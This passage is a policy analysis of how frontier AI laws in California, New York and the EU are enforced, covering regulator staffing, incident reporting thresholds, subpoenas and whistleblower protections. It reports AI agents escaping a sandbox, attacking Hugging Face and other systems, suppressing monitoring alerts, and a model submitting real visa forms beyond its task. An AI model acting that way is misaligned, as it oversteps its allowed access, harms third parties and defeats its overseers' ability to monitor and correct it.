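An inspector enforcing a prescriptive building code can compare a wall with an approved drawing, but under a performance-based code the inspector may have to judge whether an unfamiliar design will keep water out for decades. New Zealand left this judgment to local authorities, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes the resulting failures to weak "feedback loops" between them and the rest of the system. A council could approve a bad design and not learn about the rot for years, while other councils approved the same design.

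The Building Industry Authority, the central regulator, reviewed North Shore City Council's inspection processes in 1995 and gave them what the council called a clean bill of health. A similar review in 2003, after the crisis had emerged, was highly critical of the same practices. The 1995 reviewers may have lacked the skill to see the problem, or the 2003 reviewers may have had the benefit of hindsight. Either way, the council got no warning while builders were putting up most of the defective homes. The council sued the Authority for negligence and lost in the Supreme Court, and *The BIA and leaky buildings* concludes that the Authority carried little or no legal liability for the crisis.

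Weak accountability and pressure to build cheaply contributed alongside poor expertise, and nobody can say exactly how much each mattered. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the episode, finds that the regime "demonstrably failed". But New Zealand's government replaced it in 2004 with another, more conservative performance-based regime. Like Ford, the government apparently blamed the system around the broad duties more than the duties themselves.

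### Counting Europe's enforcers

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. She told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

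Other counts differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure of 36 just before the Commission's new powers began in August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* found about 40 people in the safety unit in September. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in two units, one for the risks of the most advanced models and one for regulation and compliance, and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in those units during 2027.

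These may be largely the same posts as the "additional 38 people" who, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), were about to start monitoring AI companies. The sum of all these figures would probably include some jobs that were still unfilled.

Forty people is a small staff for the systemic risks they have to assess, which include chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. Split evenly, each of those four groups would get about ten people. The emphasis on cybersecurity suited the incidents of 2026, but it would help less in judging a developer's tests for biological weapons. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, but outside advisers cannot replace staff who follow one company all year.

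The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The later figure of "more than 140" suggests that it fell short or that other people left. At the time of the article, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

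Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the Commission fills all the posts it expects in 2027, the two units will have about 111 people, some of whom will have other duties. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its target may be somewhat high. But the Commission's staff already have difficult questions to judge. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That month, Pour Demain and other groups complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for enough capacity to verify claims about computing use and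 test results.

### New York and California

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust has few staff. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, which is good preparation for finding out whether a developer follows its own internal controls. The office will also need people who have built or run tests for dangerous abilities, so that it can judge whether such a test was any good.

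The office had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). From January it will receive their incident reports and quarterly risk assessments, and it must write an annual report on the safety of frontier models. A small staff could spend most of its time on this paperwork.

A different team, which Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November, will bring lawsuits under the RAISE Act. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit's duties include dealing with online scams, chatbot features that are harmful to children, chatbots' responses to suicidal users, and intimate images made with AI. The unit will also lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations. Cases about children and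 scams have identifiable victims who complain, so they may leave the unit little time to read safety frameworks.

California splits the work less helpfully. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. The emergency office usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and the Attorney General's staff usually handle litigation, so neither office is an obvious place for people who can evaluate AI models to work. In September Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up the state's system for independent audits, which would bring in outside expertise.

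StateScoop also reports a survey by an association of state chief information officers, in which 75 per cent of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56 per cent had no dedicated AI budget. The survey mostly concerns states' own use of AI and does not measure enforcement, but it suggests that an attorney general can't expect to borrow many experts from the rest of state government.

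### Expertise in one place and power in another

The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as a government taskforce on frontier AI, has the opposite problem from California. Its specialists test the most advanced models, but it can't fine developers or order them to delay a release.

| Body | Expertise | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Specialists in testing frontier models | None to penalise; it depends on cooperation |
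| European AI Office | More than 40 people in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | Can demand information and access to models; the Commission can fine |
| New York's oversight office | First full-time hire in September 2026, a compliance lawyer | Registers developers, makes rules, receives reports |
| New York Attorney General | A new unit, led by a lawyer from the office | Sues for breaches from January 2027 |
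| California Attorney General | Mainly litigation | Sues for breaches |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Mainly emergency management | Receives reports but cannot sue under SB 53 |

An institute could lend its experts to an enforcer, but developers might then cooperate less with the institute. Mine managers in New South Wales became guarded once they thought inspectors might use their answers in court, and a developer that lets the institute test an unreleased model could react the same way.

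All of these bodies have to compete with the companies they watch for the few people who can find flaws in a developer's tests. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic took in that much about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026, though only part of its revenue is available for salaries.

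### When is supervision justified?

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that governments should supervise companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A supervisor in this sense has both the power to gather information and a good deal of discretion in using it. Because discretion is risky, the article sets three tests:

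1. No other approach to regulation could achieve the objective.
2. The objective is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion.
3. Supervision could actually achieve it.

The first test is hard to meet because detailed rules go out of date, safety frameworks depend on what developers choose to promise, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. Opponents of supervision could answer that these methods might work together even if each fails alone, perhaps with compulsory insurance added. New Zealand's leaky buildings are evidence against relying on insurance. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* suggests that neither insurers nor the courts identified and priced the main causes of the leaks. Insurers would presumably find it even harder to price a disaster that has never happened.

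On the second test, the deaths a catastrophe could cause are a strong reason for supervision. Official discretion also carries risks, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June showed. But officials used that discretion without a standing supervisor, so refusing to create one does not avoid those risks. A supervisor with published procedures and a right of appeal might be less arbitrary than an export-control letter.

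The third test depends on staff, and it helps that there are few companies to supervise. A team of ten for each of the four companies the article names would take 40 people. That is roughly the size of the EU's safety unit, but the unit also has other work. California could not pass the test with its present division of labour. A state that creates a supervisor before it can find the staff may repeat the experience of the SEC, which had a scheme for overseeing investment banks but hardly anybody inspecting them.

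### Where could the experts come from?

Regulators can find expert staff most quickly in the industry. The AI Office's safety unit recruited one of its early members from Google and another from the UK institute. In a secondment, a company lends the regulator an employee for a year or two and expects them back. Australian nursing-home inspectors who hoped for a job in the industry sympathised with it more, although this explained little about how tough they were. Secondees already have a job in the industry, so its influence on them may be stronger. The regulator could keep them away from their own employer's cases, but there are so few frontier developers that they would then be judging its direct competitors and perhaps seeing those competitors' secrets. Permanent recruits who must wait before returning to the industry are safer but cost more.

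Fees on developers can help pay for staff and expertise. New York makes large developers fund its oversight office, which spares taxpayers the expense and may make the office less vulnerable to cuts when the state is short of money. But a handful of companies then pay the whole bill. They will want a say in how the office spends the money, and officials may worry about losing a company's fees if a new rule persuades it to stop serving the state. A formula fixed in law would at least prevent a company from bargaining over its own fee.

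Illinois and California are turning to independent auditors, who can specialise and pay more than a state office. Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Ford notes that the SEC relied only on ratings from agencies it had officially recognised, and that its strict entry requirements helped three agencies dominate the market. Regulators did not examine those agencies closely, and banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage securities. If developers choose and pay their auditors, and only two or three firms qualify, the auditors will have similar reasons to be lenient. A state also needs some experts of its own to tell a good audit from a bad one. In 1995, New Zealand's central regulator was in effect auditing the councils' inspectors, and it approved the methods it later condemned.

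AI tools could help a small team most by reading large volumes of records. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working for more than two days, and no office of ten people could read all their records by hand. But the most capable tools come from the companies under supervision. A supervisor who used OpenAI's model to examine OpenAI's records would be relying on the company to check itself, and OpenAI has disclosed that some of its own agents suppressed monitoring alerts. Using a rival's model reduces this problem, though both models might miss the same faults. The supervisor could also plant known faults in a set of records and see how many the tool finds, but this would require someone on staff who can recognize a serious fault.

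## Can enforcers find out what happens inside AI developers?

Even expert officials can judge only the evidence they receive. Broad duties make this harder, because a breach is often a decision made inside the company. Police can catch a speeding driver with a radar gun, but when a developer shortens a safety test or decides that a model falls just below the danger threshold the developer set, outsiders see nothing unless something goes wrong. The state may then have to prove what managers knew at the time, and most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

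The laws offer several routes to that evidence:

| Route | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Signatories of the Code of Practice mostly report to the AI Office instead |
| Confidential risk summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model |
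| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Formal demands | The Attorney General's general powers | The Attorney General's general powers | The Commission can demand information and fine a provider for a misleading answer |
| Access to models | None | None | The Commission can test a model in some circumstances |
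| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some safety staff | General labour law | The EU's whistleblower directive |

### What developers publish, and what they file in secret

Public reports can expose a possible breach without help from insiders. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework after comparing two documents the company had published. But the group could not check whether the safeguards and tests were as good as OpenAI described. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

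The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General could ask for that version later, but the act doesn't require any official to check the redactions when they are made.

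The confidential summaries cover the use of models inside the company before release, a danger that public reports can easily miss. One of the models in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. Developers can send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

A developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement doesn't settle what happens if it assesses very little. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has a reason to skip or weaken its assessments if only an assessment triggers a report and the law sets no minimum standard for one. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the developer's safety framework to describe how it assesses internal use and by making departures from the framework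 a violation. But the state would still have trouble noticing if a developer skipped an assessment.

The summaries may also fail to reach the people who need them. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may read them. The act lets the emergency office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. Nor does the act expressly give them to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue under it. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since the federal government would want to hear about a surprising discovery about an unreleased model.

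### What counts as an incident?

California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Pho reported in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so the attack would probably not have been reportable there either.

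Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The remaining one has several parts, which Arnold and Llerena take in turn:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents arguably did, but they may simply have used every available means to finish a task.
- It must have done so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability, not trying to make them deceive the company, so this part is arguably met.
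- The episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was small and a disaster with 50 casualties is a long way from a stolen answer key.

(KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out the deception itself.)

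A developer might have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it could tell whether it had to report it, although a main purpose of reporting is to get incidents investigated. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, and say California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The act did not get the state enough information in its first year, at least about the best-known incident of 2026.

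The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. A report has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. Morrison Foerster lists the same four items for New York. None of them would show how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether it had missed earlier warnings. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) says that state laws also do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. An enforcer would need that evidence to prove carelessness a year later.

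The European rules cover more. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI. But the European rules do not require an independent investigation either.

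Nobody has published figures on how many incident reports California has received. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A total of zero could mean that nothing crossed the very high threshold, or that developers had failed to notice or report something that did.

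### Who noticed first?

The table shows how some of the incidents of 2026 came to light.

| Incident | Who seems to have noticed first | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May | Unclear | Reuters reported it months later |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website, in May and August | Anthropic, which told the government | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
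| An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI, which paused the model | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models got into other organisations' systems | Unclear | The developers disclosed incidents themselves |

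None of these incidents seems to have become public through a mandatory report. According to GovAI, what the public knows came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that their agents broke into. In July, KQED warned that other developers might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Meta, one of the companies it named, has since disclosed some.

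Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Accounts of what happened next differ slightly. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI says that Hugging Face told it. Saunders, in the newsletter *AIPolitics 25*, summarises a Reuters investigation, according to which OpenAI found the answer in its own logs and called Hugging Face, which had already called the FBI. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face went public. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when Reuters asked which.

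On any of these accounts, the victim knew about the attack before the developer did. That is a serious problem for a law whose 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer *discovers* an incident. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents, and discovers them later, so it has less to report than a careful rival. New York's deadline can also run from when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. This makes it harder to ignore warnings, but a company that wasn't monitoring for incidents would still not receive any.

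Anthropic voluntarily reported an embarrassing incident involving a visa form. Its model was supposed to fill in a practice copy, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The government did not process any of the applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process. The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training. The task force's statement is not a statute, so it is hard to say what would happen to a developer that kept quiet.

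### The argument over OpenAI's subpoenas

When reports fall short, an enforcer can demand answers. SB 53 doesn't give any official new power to do this, but the Attorney General could already issue subpoenas under other laws. He served one on OpenAI on 30 September.

In his November complaint, he alleged that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to his office, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also alleged that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The California Department of Justice complained that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

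OpenAI gives a different account. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and said it had notified the affected organisations and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office.

Both accounts could be largely true. A company can publish a great deal and still withhold its internal emails, alerts and test records. OpenAI may also have had fair objections to the subpoenas' demands, and so far the public has seen mainly the state's description of its answers. The gap between 27 and 80 suggests concealment but doesn't prove it, because some of the other incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. It also suggests that anyone relying on OpenAI's public disclosures would have known about only a third of its losses of control.

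The independent report is the best evidence for OpenAI's openness, but its scope was limited. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack because OpenAI gave them access. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The researchers could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents did, but the agreement excluded what the staff did, which an enforcer would need to know to prove fault.

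Other officials have sought information. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records about the July intrusion under the state's consumer protection law. Fifteen states joined in a demand for transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress asked for key records and got little. Such overlapping requests are to be expected when no single regulator has a right to the answers.

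Suing may eventually get California more information than its subpoenas did. Each side in a lawsuit can normally demand the other's documents and question its witnesses, and a judge can punish a refusal. But this takes months or years, and OpenAI could keep testing new models in the meantime.

### What a bank supervisor would see

Bank examiners can ask for board papers, risk models and internal audits without waiting for an incident or suspecting a breach. American law requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 to 18 months, depending on its size and condition, and some examiners work inside the largest banks year-round. An examiner with similar access to OpenAI could have asked about the irregular activity in May, and might have noticed if the company's explanation changed in June.

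Access alone would not guarantee that enforcers find out what happens inside AI developers. The SEC and the FSA had similar access to financial firms before the 2008 crisis and used it too little.

The European Commission's powers come closest to a bank supervisor's. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider that refuses. But it can use Article 92 only to investigate systemic risks, or when the documents were not enough to judge compliance. Neither article puts officials inside a developer, so the Commission still has to know that there is something to ask about.

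California may move in this direction. In November a state report recommended that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. California has not yet put these recommendations into law. Testing during training would catch problems that a report at release comes too late to prevent. Testers would still need the right to choose their own questions, which METR and Redwood did not have.

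### Who can blow the whistle?

Employees often know about a bad decision long before officials do. SB 53 protects whistleblowing by a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not include an engineer who maintains the test computers and notices that they are poorly isolated. Contractors and outside testers do not seem to qualify, because the definition uses the word "employee". According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

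To be protected, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53.

An employee who reports a danger has to judge whether it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, which is hard to infer from seeing an AI agent somewhere it shouldn't be. A violation is easier to judge if the safety framework contains precise promises. A tester who knows that the framework requires 200 hours of testing, and that the company stopped after 50, has good grounds to report it. If the framework commits the company only to "appropriate" testing, the tester has to guess what a court would consider appropriate, as would the Attorney General.

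Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But SB 53 does not forbid dangerous testing as such, so an engineer outside the covered group who reports something alarming but possibly legal may have less protection than a safety tester who reports the same thing.

The special protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to journalists, even though Reuters revealed both the German incident and new details of the July attack.

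A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, which is the ordinary civil standard. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award legal fees and order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to grant that relief, the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up.

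These are fairly strong rights for someone who has already lost a job. SB 53 does less to encourage employees to risk reporting, because it offers no reward and its million-dollar penalty clause does not mention retaliation. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This could alert a board to a problem that managers have ignored, but it gives the state no information unless the employee also reports outside the company.

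New York's act does not seem to have equivalent provisions, so staff there depend on the state's labour law. That law is in some respects broader than California's special protection, because it covers former employees and some contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if no rule has been broken. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and former staff, and requires only that they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It is less clear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco who contacted the AI Office.

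GovAI's account of how the public learned about recent incidents doesn't include whistleblowers. This is only weak evidence that the whistleblower protections don't work, because the Attorney General may have received confidential reports that nobody outside his office knows about. His first yearly totals should make this a little clearer.

### Secrets and false alarms

Developers have reasonable objections to telling officials more. A full account of the July attack would have described a previously unknown software flaw, which other attackers could have exploited if the software's maker had not yet fixed it. Details of how a company trains and tests its models would also help competitors. SB 53 addresses these concerns by exempting incident reports, risk summaries and covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

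However, keeping reports secret limits outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena observe that when OpenAI described the July attack publicly, researchers and employees of rival companies quickly began asking better questions about it. A confidential report to a state office would not have had that benefit. An agency could get some of the benefit of disclosure by publishing a delayed version without the technical details, or by warning companies that use the vulnerable software.

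Another objection is that trivial reports could overwhelm officials. The emergency office told Mission Local that the act was never meant to collect a report of every security lapse at an AI company. That is sensible, but the present threshold is far from requiring that. If OpenAI's 80 losses of control all happened within a year, reporting every one would have meant fewer than two short reports a week.

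Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the most worrying events, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, even when they cause no harm. For less urgent events they suggest periodic reports, which would save time. A company still trying to contain an incident could send a brief notice first and the details later. They would also let an agency refine the categories by making rules, so it could stop asking about events it already understood.

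Mandatory reporting could also be fairer to companies that are already candid. A developer that volunteers information now invites more scrutiny than one that says nothing, and California has used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in court. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident, a company would no longer stand out merely for being honest. But an agency would still need a way to check the reports, because the developer with the fewest might be the safest or might have the worst monitoring.
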